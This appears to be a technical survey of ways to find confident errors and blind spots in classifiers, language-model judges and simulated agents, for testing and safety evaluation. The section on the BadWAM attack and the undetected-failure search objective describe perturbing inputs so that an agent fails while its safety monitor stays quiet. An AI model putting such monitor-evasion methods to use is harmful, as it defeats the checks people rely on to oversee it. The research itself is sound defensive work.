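A developer who can't list the possible failures in advance can check the system's answers on real cases. To save effort, people usually check only the uncertain ones. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a person verifies whether a photo shows a cat only if the model is unsure. This misses unknown unknowns, where the model is confident but wrong, so some checks have to cover confident answers.

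### The cost of random checks

If one confident prediction in 1,000 is wrong, an expert who labels randomly chosen confident predictions needs 1,000 labels, on average, to find one error. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 3,000 checks and a rate of 0.1%, this chance is about 5%, so finding no errors in 3,000 checks puts the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

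This bound requires no assumptions about the model or the causes of its errors, but it applies only to the population that supplied the sample. Checks on simulated drives bound the error rate in the simulator, not on the road. The bound also covers only the overall error rate. If one encounter in 100,000 involves an ambulance, 3,000 random checks have a 3% chance of including one, so a car that failed at every ambulance would probably still pass the audit.

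### Paying people to beat the classifier

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier gets 95% of each kind of page right, a random sample of 20,000 pages will contain about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier will miss one of them. Reviewers checking the sample would find that page along with about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

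Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to find pages the classifier would get wrong. Trusted reviewers then judged each page. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easy to find, so the researchers created a separate task for each kind of error. Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying up to 50 cents for an error made with full confidence and less for errors made with lower confidence.

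For comparison, reviewers checked pages sampled equally from every level of confidence. They found errors on 9% of these pages for the hate speech classifier and 16% for a second classifier, which looked for adult content. Among the pages that workers submitted, the error rates were 27% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' advantage, because they saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the percentages leave out the pages they discarded.

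The errors that the workers found also had something in common. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of them, it classified the rest well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. The model did poorly on the pages from the sampled check, so the two methods had found different kinds of error.

Workers could use knowledge that the classifier lacked, much as an experienced driver could think of ambulances without having seen the simulator's data. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (Vandenhof, 2019) gives workers more guidance. A program derives readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers try to find exceptions. If a driving agent's rule were "keep driving when the lane is open", many people would think of an ambulance as an exception.

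### Searching where errors have already turned up

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed an automatic way to choose which cases an expert should label. It starts with a pool of unlabelled cases that the model has assigned to one class with more than 65% confidence. It doesn't need the model's training data or any knowledge of how the model works.

The method first divides the pool into groups, aiming for members with similar features and confidence. A short list of conditions on the features defines each group. Finding the best division would take too much computation, so the method adds one group at a time, favouring those that cover many of the remaining cases.

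It then treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After labelling one case from each group, the expert labels a case from the group with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here *ū<sub>i</sub>* is the average reward from group *i*, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of labels it has received, and *N* is the total number of labels. Each confident error earns 1 point, minus a small penalty for labelling. Without that penalty, a group with 6 errors in 10 labels scores 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30, and a group with 1 error in 2 labels scores 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08. The next label goes to the second group, because two labels provide little information about it. As a group runs out of unlabelled cases, its older results count for less.

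In the example of black dogs and white or brown cats, the pool contains every test picture that the classifier confidently called a cat. Three of the groups were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The search labelled few of the white cats, which the classifier usually got right. It often labelled chihuahuas until none were left, and kept returning to the brown dogs.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections whose training data differed from the test data in a known way.

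| Data | Gap in the training data |
|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | Some groups of negative sentences removed |
| 10,000 sentences about films, subjective or objective | Some groups of sentences removed |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews, positive or negative | Electronics reviews only; tested on book reviews |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Only black dogs, and no black cats |

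The budget was 20% of the pool. The entropy of the distribution of errors across groups was 32% to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes, so the errors were concentrated in fewer groups. On all four collections, the full method came closest to an ideal search that always picks the best group. Lakkaraju and colleagues plot these gains but don't give overall percentages.

Two rival methods labelled the cases least similar to the training data, much as a distance detector would flag them. They did worse than the bandit search, even though they had access to the training data and it did not. In these tests, a limited number of correct labels was therefore more useful than a measure of novelty.

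### When the search is no better than chance

The method relies on confident errors forming clusters that the available features can describe. Suppose a pool of 1,000 predictions contains 50 errors, the program has divided the pool into ten groups of 100, and the expert can label 200 cases. If all the errors are in one group, labelling ten cases from each group finds about 5 of them, and labelling the other 90 cases in that group finds the rest. If each group contains 5 errors, the expert finds about 10 errors however the 200 labels are divided among the groups, the same as with random checking.

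The second case can also occur when errors cluster but the features don't show it. If a car's records contain only the simulator's grid, ambulances will be scattered among the other vehicles. But the search can use features that the agent doesn't. If the records include camera images, for example, a program could group scenes with flashing lights. In either case, the pool must already contain ambulances.

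Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the bandit earns as much for finding a near-duplicate as for finding a new kind of error. It also ignores how much of a blind spot its finds cover and whether a given error is common or rare. In their test with cats and dogs, the bandit's first finds were mostly similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. They propose scoring the whole set of discovered errors *S* by how well it covers the pool:

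$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x,q)$$

Each case *x* adds to the score its confidence *c<sub>x</sub>* multiplied by its similarity to the nearest discovered error. Suppose there are two blind spots of ten cases each, all with a confidence of 0.9, and similarity is 1 within a blind spot and 0 between them. The first error found adds 9 points. A second error adds another 9 if it is in the other blind spot, and nothing if it is in the same one.

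A search designed to maximise this measure of coverage scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on the four collections. On average, it reached 61% of the score of a search given the locations of all the errors. The bandit was not designed to maximise coverage, so its lower score is partly due to the choice of measure.

### Errors that the model's confidence already implies

A confidence of 65% means that about one answer in three should be wrong. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that a search with this threshold may simply find the errors that the confidence had already predicted. They propose dividing the number of errors found by the number expected:

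$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q}(1-c_q)}$$

The sum covers every case *q* that the expert labelled. If each of 50 labelled cases has a confidence of 70%, we should expect 15 errors. A search that finds 15 errors has a ratio of 1 and shows no overconfidence.

Maurer and Bennette also found that labelling the least confident cases in the pool scored higher on coverage than Bansal and Weld's search on all four collections, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette used 1,000 random subsets of each collection and 100 labels per search. They explain that the coverage score gives credit for errors near confident predictions, even if the errors themselves have low confidence, so many easily found errors just above the threshold can score higher than a few serious ones.

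*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) repeated the comparison with 50 labels per search, after correcting each classifier's confidence on separate data. On pictures of pets and footwear, the bandit and coverage searches had ratios close to 1, about the same as random sampling. On portraits, all of these methods had ratios near 2, because the classifier had trained on colour photographs and was badly overconfident on the grey test images.

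Their own search did better. For each picture, they measured the smallest pixel change that would alter the classifier's answer, and compared it with the usual change for pictures on which the classifier was similarly confident. They first labelled the pictures that needed unusually little change. On the pets, this search found four times as many errors as expected in the first 20 labels, and more than twice as many after 50.

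The ranking uses no labels, so a classifier can contain some information about its errors that its confidence doesn't reflect. Bennette and colleagues suggest that these pictures contain evidence for the right answer, such as a dog's dark nose, and that a small change lets it outweigh the evidence for the wrong answer. An agent that had learned nothing about ambulances would have no such evidence to use.

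### A map of an agent's blind spots

These searches evaluate each prediction separately against one right answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues designed a method for agents, which often have several acceptable actions. The method learns a blind-spot map, which gives the probability that each simulator state is a blind spot. The agent asks for help when this probability passes a threshold.

The map learns from an expert who sees the full real situation. In demonstrations, the expert performs the task and the agent records each state where it would have acted differently. In corrections, the agent performs the task and the expert interrupts unacceptable actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested labels from randomly chosen states, though it would be unrealistic to ask a person to provide these.

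Aliasing adds noise to every kind of feedback. One unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but acceptable actions can't prove that it is safe, however many are observed. If 1% of the encounters that appear as *z* involve an ambulance, 30 random encounters will include no ambulance 74% of the time. Demonstrations add another kind of noise, because an expert may choose a different action from the agent when both are acceptable. The expert can remove this noise by reviewing each difference afterwards.

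Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which alternates between estimating which states are blind spots and estimating how often each type of label is wrong. They then train a classifier to extend the results to states the expert never labelled. Because blind spots are rare, they repeat those examples during training and then adjust the threshold so that the classifier flags a realistic share of states.

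Tests of the method used two simple games, each with a training version and a changed version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, a paddle moves under falling fruit. In the changed version, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad, and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly under it. The agent receives only the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In FlappyBird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes. In the changed version, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them, but it can't detect what the pipes are made of.

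A program trained on the changed version acted as the expert. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to the worst mistakes. The table gives F1 scores for Catcher on states without expert labels. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the map flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Harmless differences count as errors | Uneven choice of states | F1, strict expert | F1, lenient expert |
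|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | No | No | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, expert's action shown | Yes | No | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations | Yes | Yes | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with review | No | Yes | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | No | Yes | 0.461 | 0.520 |

The choice of states mattered more than the noise in the labels. A skilled player avoids bad fruit, so demonstrations contain few of the dangerous positions the agent would reach. A lenient expert's corrections come when the agent gets into trouble, which may be why they did best among the realistic kinds of feedback.

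Ramakrishnan and colleagues then let the agent use the map to decide when to ask for help. These are the results for FlappyBird:

| Agent | Reward, strict expert | Share of steps with a question | Reward, lenient expert | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Map from demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Map from demonstrations with review | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
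| Map from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

With the lenient expert's corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of steps. With reviewed demonstrations, it did worse than an agent that never asked. The expert flew low from the start, and on review judged the agent's different choices in those early states acceptable. The map therefore marked those states as safe, and the agent flew high into a region that no demonstration had covered.

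Catcher suited the method because the bad fruit fell only on the right, so its position was a visible clue to the blind spot. The method would need a similar clue to work for ambulances. Corrections also require someone to watch the agent in the real world and intervene before it does damage.

### Language models that propose and label errors

Expert time is the main resource these methods require, and language models can do some of the work. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) gave people and GPT-3.5 confident errors made by smaller language models. For each error, they asked for a likely cause, then a different cause that might produce other errors, then new training examples based on both.

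After retraining on GPT-3.5's examples, the smaller models made 22% fewer confident errors on average, and 16% fewer after retraining on the human examples. Accuracy hardly changed. The human work cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5's cost $46. People did better at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but several of them did not fully understand a less familiar task, and in one test their examples increased the number of confident errors. They also noticed things that GPT-3.5 missed. One worker realised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference.

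Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) also automated the search in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*. GPT-4o writes questions and answers from paragraphs of Wikipedia, and another model tries to answer the questions without the text. When that model gets most of the questions about a paragraph wrong, the program retrieves similar paragraphs and tests it on those. The program stops searching from paragraphs that no longer lead to errors, and continues until the budget runs out. Across eight models, the average error rate on these questions was 38%, compared with 30% for an earlier method, AutoBencher. These rates include all errors, whatever the model's confidence.

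GPT-4o wrote the questions and was also one of the eight models tested. It could help expose its own errors because it took the answers from the paragraph it was reading, not from its memory. Five students checked 1,000 of its questions against the source text and found every answer correct. This approach needs a written source that contains the answer, and a car in traffic usually doesn't have one.

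*ProbeLLM* (2026) aims to find many distinct failure patterns within a fixed budget, with several examples of each. Like the coverage score, this makes a search less likely to collect near-duplicates.

### Whether the labeller shares the blind spot

A labeller without a reliable source may make the same errors as the model it is checking. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this overlap in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested two fast models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which grade text by assigning a probability to each permitted answer, against three language models on 5,003 grading decisions with human labels. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

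On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The developers' more expensive models made the same errors. Sending a fast model's doubtful cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

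Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. Most of the models gave lower grades than the human raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. If so, the models would agree with each other because they all received the same incomplete instructions.

With so much overlap, a labeller can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose 100,000 confident answers contain 100 errors and the labeller repeats 96 of them. If it raises no false alarms, it flags at most 4 answers, and a developer who trusted it would put the error rate at 0.004% or less instead of 0.1%. A human who then checked the remaining answers at random would have to label more than 1,000 of them, on average, to find each error.

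Choosing a better model as the labeller may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate, or share a developer or base architecture. Adding more labellers brings limited gains. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of models would provide less information than five independent judges.

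A language model trained on real photographs may share fewer blind spots with a driving agent trained in a simulator, because the language model's training data probably included many ambulances. It would still need the camera image, not just the agent's state *z*. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. If confident errors are rare, a small random set may contain too few to be informative. If one in 1,000 confident answers is wrong, a random sample of 500 contains no errors about 61% of the time.

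## Finding failures by adversarial search in simulators

Labels are much easier to get in a simulator. The program tracks the position of every object, so it can detect a crash without an expert, and it can repeat the test thousands of times. In adversarial search, an optimiser looks for failures by varying how a run starts or what disturbs it along the way, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It uses each result to make the next run harder for the agent.

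### An objective for likely, undetected failures

An optimiser with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. Let *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) be the probability density of disturbance *x<sub>t</sub>* when the simulator is in state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and let *E* be the set of failure states. Their objective is

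$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T \in E$$

To find failures that a detector would miss, we can add a second condition:

$$\max_{t \le T}\, g(o_t) \le \tau$$

Here *g*(*o<sub>t</sub>*) is the detector's score for the agent's observation at step *t*, and τ is now the alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the search has tried three disturbances.

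| Disturbance | Probability | Result | Highest detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out, then steps back | 1 in 100 | No crash | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian sprints into the road | 1 in 1,000 | Crash | 0.9 |
| Pedestrian walks out from behind a van | 1 in 10,000 | Crash | 0.3 |

With the original objective, the search selects the sprinting pedestrian. When the second condition is added, it selects the pedestrian behind the van, because that crash does not set off an alarm.

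Early in a search, most runs end safely, so the optimiser needs a signal that it is getting closer to a failure. Lee and colleagues treat the optimiser as a reinforcement learning agent with its own reward. It receives log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) at each step, and these terms sum to the logarithm of the product above. At the end of the run it receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the vehicles missed each other. A search for undetected failures could also subtract a penalty whenever the detector's highest score exceeds τ.

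### Aircraft and pedestrians

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The optimiser controlled how the pilots flew, except for the climbs and descents that the system ordered. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and explores the promising branches more often.

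The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In some three-aircraft cases, the system directed all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault, which can arise because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs.

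Other failures the search found were less useful. In some, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived toward another as they passed. Lee and colleagues note that this is even rarer in reality than in their simulator, because real pilots receive early traffic alerts that the simulator left out. The search can only rank failures by the simulator's probabilities, so an omission like this distorts the ranking.

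Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their optimiser controlled the pedestrians and the sensor noise. They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. They did not compare either method with random testing. With two pedestrians, the network needed about 1 million simulator steps, while a single tree search took about 16 million on average. They reported about 1.6 billion for tree search because they multiplied that average by 100 to allow for repeat runs.

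In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so these results did not help the designers improve the car. In the third, the car ignored a pedestrian until they had stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

### Learning where to search from weaker agents

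Miss distance guides the search only if the designer can measure how close a run came to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) assumed that the tester learns only whether the agent failed. A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that the optimiser gets almost no feedback, so they collected failures from earlier in its training, when it failed more often but in related ways.

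They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents in each domain. The driving agent had to avoid hitting walls, and the humanoid had to stay standing.

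| | Simulated driving | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Expected runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

Random testing would take about 77 hours to find one fall by the humanoid agent. Guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. To have a 95% chance of finding one failure, random testing would need more than 300,000 runs, which is more than the agent had trained on.

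The predictor scores a situation before the agent acts, so it is itself a detector, trained only in simulation. It succeeded because it learned from recorded failures instead of relying on the agent's confidence, which is encouraging for errors that the simulator can reproduce. But every starting condition came from the agent's training distribution, so the experiment did not test novel situations. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the method would not be enough if the final agent's failures looked nothing like the earlier ones.

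### From failures found to a failure rate

A guided search deliberately picks difficult cases, so the share of its runs that fail is far higher than the agent's normal failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. If the simulator normally produces starting condition *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the search picks it with probability *q*(*x*), the estimated failure rate is

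$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the search has some chance of picking every condition that can cause a failure.

Suppose 1% of simulated drives include a sharp bend, where the agent crashes 9% of the time. On the other 99%, it crashes once in 10,000 drives. The overall crash rate is 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.1%. A thousand random drives would include one crash on average, but 37% of the time they would include none.

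Now suppose the tester runs 500 drives with sharp bends and 500 without. Each sharp-bend crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other crash has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The tester can expect 45 crashes on sharp bends, which give an estimate of 45 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.09%. There is also about a 5% chance of a crash on one of the other drives. One such crash would raise the estimate to 0.29%, because it has 99 times the weight of a crash on a sharp bend.

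Finding one failure quickly and estimating the failure rate therefore require different test conditions. The quickest way to find a crash is to test only sharp bends. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the search picks each condition in proportion to *p*(*x*) times the square root of that condition's failure probability. In this example, 23% of the drives would then include sharp bends, and the estimate would need about a sixth as many runs as random testing for the same precision.

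Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. On driving, importance sampling needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000.

The same formula can estimate the rate of undetected failures if *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 only when the agent fails and the detector raises no alarm. As with random checks on simulated drives, this rate applies to the simulator, not to the road.

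### Generated traffic and robot scenes

Recent searches often use generative models to make scenes more realistic. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) describes a shift from altering vehicles' paths to steering diffusion models, which build a traffic scene step by step from random noise. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a single traffic model both to drive the car and to generate aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking by other vehicles. This avoids training a second model, but if the shared training data lacks a kind of event, the planner may not have learned to handle it and the tests may not include it.

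Other searches use information about the agent under test. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, looked for near misses in the CARLA driving simulator and then tested small variations of them. Their method found 128.7% more failures than random testing and was 2.49 times as fast. *FATE-VLA* (2026) trained a model to predict which tests four robot systems would fail, and raised the failure rate by up to 29.7% over random testing. These gains are much smaller than those of Uesato's team, probably because random tests find many failures when a system fails often.

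*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) steers another vehicle to exploit a particular planner's weaknesses. The optimiser uses a simplified copy of the planner to calculate how each change in the other vehicle's path affects the risk of a collision. One planner, DiffusionDrive, had detected the threatening vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions but failed to react properly. A detector could in principle use that information.

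Tests on real hardware are scarcer. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested robot policies inside a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show. The researchers used image-editing software to add hazards to images of real scenes. In one generated video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers then set up these scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. The paper doesn't report how many of the predicted failures they tried to reproduce, so these examples don't show how often such predictions hold on a real robot.

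The video model's general accuracy was checked against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in its videos, and each run lasted only eight seconds.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predicted a robot policy's failures from edited photographs, without simulating the robot's movements. They changed the lighting, the background or the nearby objects in photographs of normal scenes, and measured how far each edited image lay from normal ones in the policy's feature space. They took the share of edited images beyond a threshold distance as the predicted failure rate. In more than 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy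 and 19 for another.

The method correctly predicted that a different table height would hurt performance more than a person standing nearby. Raising or lowering the table cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. A distance detector can therefore predict which visible changes will hurt performance. But the researchers set the threshold so that the share of normal images beyond it matched the policy's failure rate under normal conditions. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of normal scenes would set off an alarm, so the method is better suited to comparing conditions than to warning about single scenes.

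### Attacks on the agent and its safety check together

An attacker can try to make an agent fail while its safety signal stays normal. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, studied robot models that predict both an action and the future that should follow. A monitor could inspect the predicted future and stop the robot if it looked dangerous. The attack adds a small change δ to the camera image, chosen to maximise

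$$D_{\text{action}}(\delta) - \lambda\, D_{\text{future}}(\delta)$$

The first term measures how much the action changes, and the second measures how much the predicted future changes. The weight λ sets how strongly the attack avoids changing the prediction. The attack could change each pixel by at most about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows success rates on 40 simulated tasks, with 20 trials per task.

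| Model | No attack | Random noise of the same maximum size | Attack on the action only | Attack that also preserves the predicted future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts action and future jointly | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts the future first, then the action | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

Trying to preserve the predicted future weakened the attack only slightly, but it reduced the average change in that prediction by just 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04. A monitor that caught the first attack might well catch the second too. A stronger reason to doubt such monitors is that the changes overlapped substantially between failed and successful runs, so no threshold could separate them cleanly.

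Random noise alone accounts for about three quarters of the drop in success, which suggests these models were fragile even without an attacker. Li, Yang and Wang ran no tests on physical robots because they could not limit in advance what a robot would do under attack. Their attacker alters the digital image directly, and they do not claim a pattern in the real world would have the same effect.

### Failures that the simulator invents or leaves out

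A simulator can record a failure that would not happen in reality. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that correctly placed a can in a basket. The physics engine then wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and separated the two so violently that the can flew out at 22 metres per second. The benchmark counted this as the robot's failure.

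Errors of this kind appeared in 40 of one robot model's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, but in only 12 of its 146 failures on 45 other tasks. Some of these runs would have failed anyway. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions with the violent separation suppressed, success on the five tasks rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%. An optimiser rewarded for every failure would probably keep returning to such errors, because they are easy to trigger and a detector that watches the robot may not flag them.

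Comparing simulators can remove some false failures. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system on the same winding road in three simulators, and the car left its lane in two of them. Their search runs each test in more than one simulator and favours tests on which the simulators agree. On average, 70% of the failures it found occurred in all three simulators, compared with 47% for a search in a single simulator and 65% for separate searches whose results were merged afterwards. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted failures on a digital twin (a more faithful virtual copy of the vehicle) better than either did alone.

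Comparing simulators, like comparing ensemble members, can't reveal an error that they all share, such as too much tyre grip. Favouring failures on which the simulators agree can also discard a real one that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. A tester who wants to find faults in the simulators should instead search for cases on which they disagree and settle those with a physical test.

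Lee's team also ran two simulators side by side, but to compare ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. Each simulator ran one of the systems, and both used the same model of the environment. From 2,700 starting positions, one search found 10 that led to near-collisions only with ACAS X, and another found 22 that did so only with the older system. This comparison shows where one system is weaker than the other, but not where the shared environment model is wrong.

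Randomising the simulator's settings extends the search, but only to changes that those settings can represent. If a developer doesn't know how slippery real roads will be, the search can vary tyre grip over a wide range and find the values at which the car stops too late. However, randomising can make a detector less sensitive, because one trained on slippery roads may classify them as familiar even if the agent still handles them badly.

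Real recordings can add situations that the designers left out. In the two-aircraft tests, a statistical model of US radar data supplied the starting positions and the pilots' normal manoeuvres, so the search used realistic probabilities. But a recording helps only if it includes the relevant detail. Radar tracks do not show whether a pilot was responding to a traffic alert, and driving logs may record an ambulance as an ordinary vehicle.

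Even a simulator that included ambulances would need a rule that counts blocking one as a failure. The video model from Choromanski's team partly avoids both problems. It was trained on a large, general video collection, so it can generate hands, scissors and laptops that nobody had modelled individually, and people judged the results. However, this knowledge comes from outside the robot's own training.

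### Retraining on the failures found

Developers can add the failures they find to the agent's training. In *Model-Aware Generation*, retraining on 50 generated scenes per planner reduced the collision rate on a separate benchmark from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another, while largely preserving normal driving. However, a lower score on a fixed benchmark doesn't show whether a new search would find different weaknesses.

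Experiments by Uesato and colleagues suggest that an agent might pass retests on its past failures and still fail elsewhere. One of their comparison methods retested the final agent on starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of these conditions but still fell when started from others. The driving agents had trained on deliberately difficult tracks and passed every relevant retest, yet the median agent still crashed about once in 1,000 random runs.

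Majumdar and colleagues found that improvements can also spread to conditions that the new training data doesn't cover. They collected new demonstrations under the three conditions that their method predicted would be worst for a robot policy, and retrained the policy on them. Success rose by a factor of two to seven under those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under others for which they had collected no new data. All of these conditions were changes in a scene that the robot's cameras could record, so the policy could have learned features that were useful for several of them.

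After retraining, a tester has to update the predictor and search again to find out whether the weakness is gone or has only moved. Suppose retraining eliminates every crash on sharp bends in the earlier example, and the failure rate falls from about 0.1% to 0.01%. A tester who reuses the old plan of 500 drives with sharp bends and 500 without has a 95% chance of finding none of the remaining crashes.

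## Measured joint failures and accident reports from systems in use

A detector helps only if it works when the agent fails, so its value depends on how often both fail on the same input. Researchers have measured joint failure directly in other separately built systems, first in ordinary computer programs and more recently in language models. Reports on driverless cars describe individual cases from the road but give far less detail about what the software computed.

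### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them on every input. It can take a majority vote among three or more programs, or treat a difference between two as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that responded to such differences. A wing-flap control system on the Airbus A310 disconnected when the outputs of its two programs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system switched its signals to red when its two programs disagreed. Neither system could raise an alarm if both of its programs made the same mistake.

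Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

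Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been joint failures on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, because programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

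Many of the shared faults came from the same gaps in the students' mathematics. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or the angle at an end point is zero. More than one student forgot one of these cases. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

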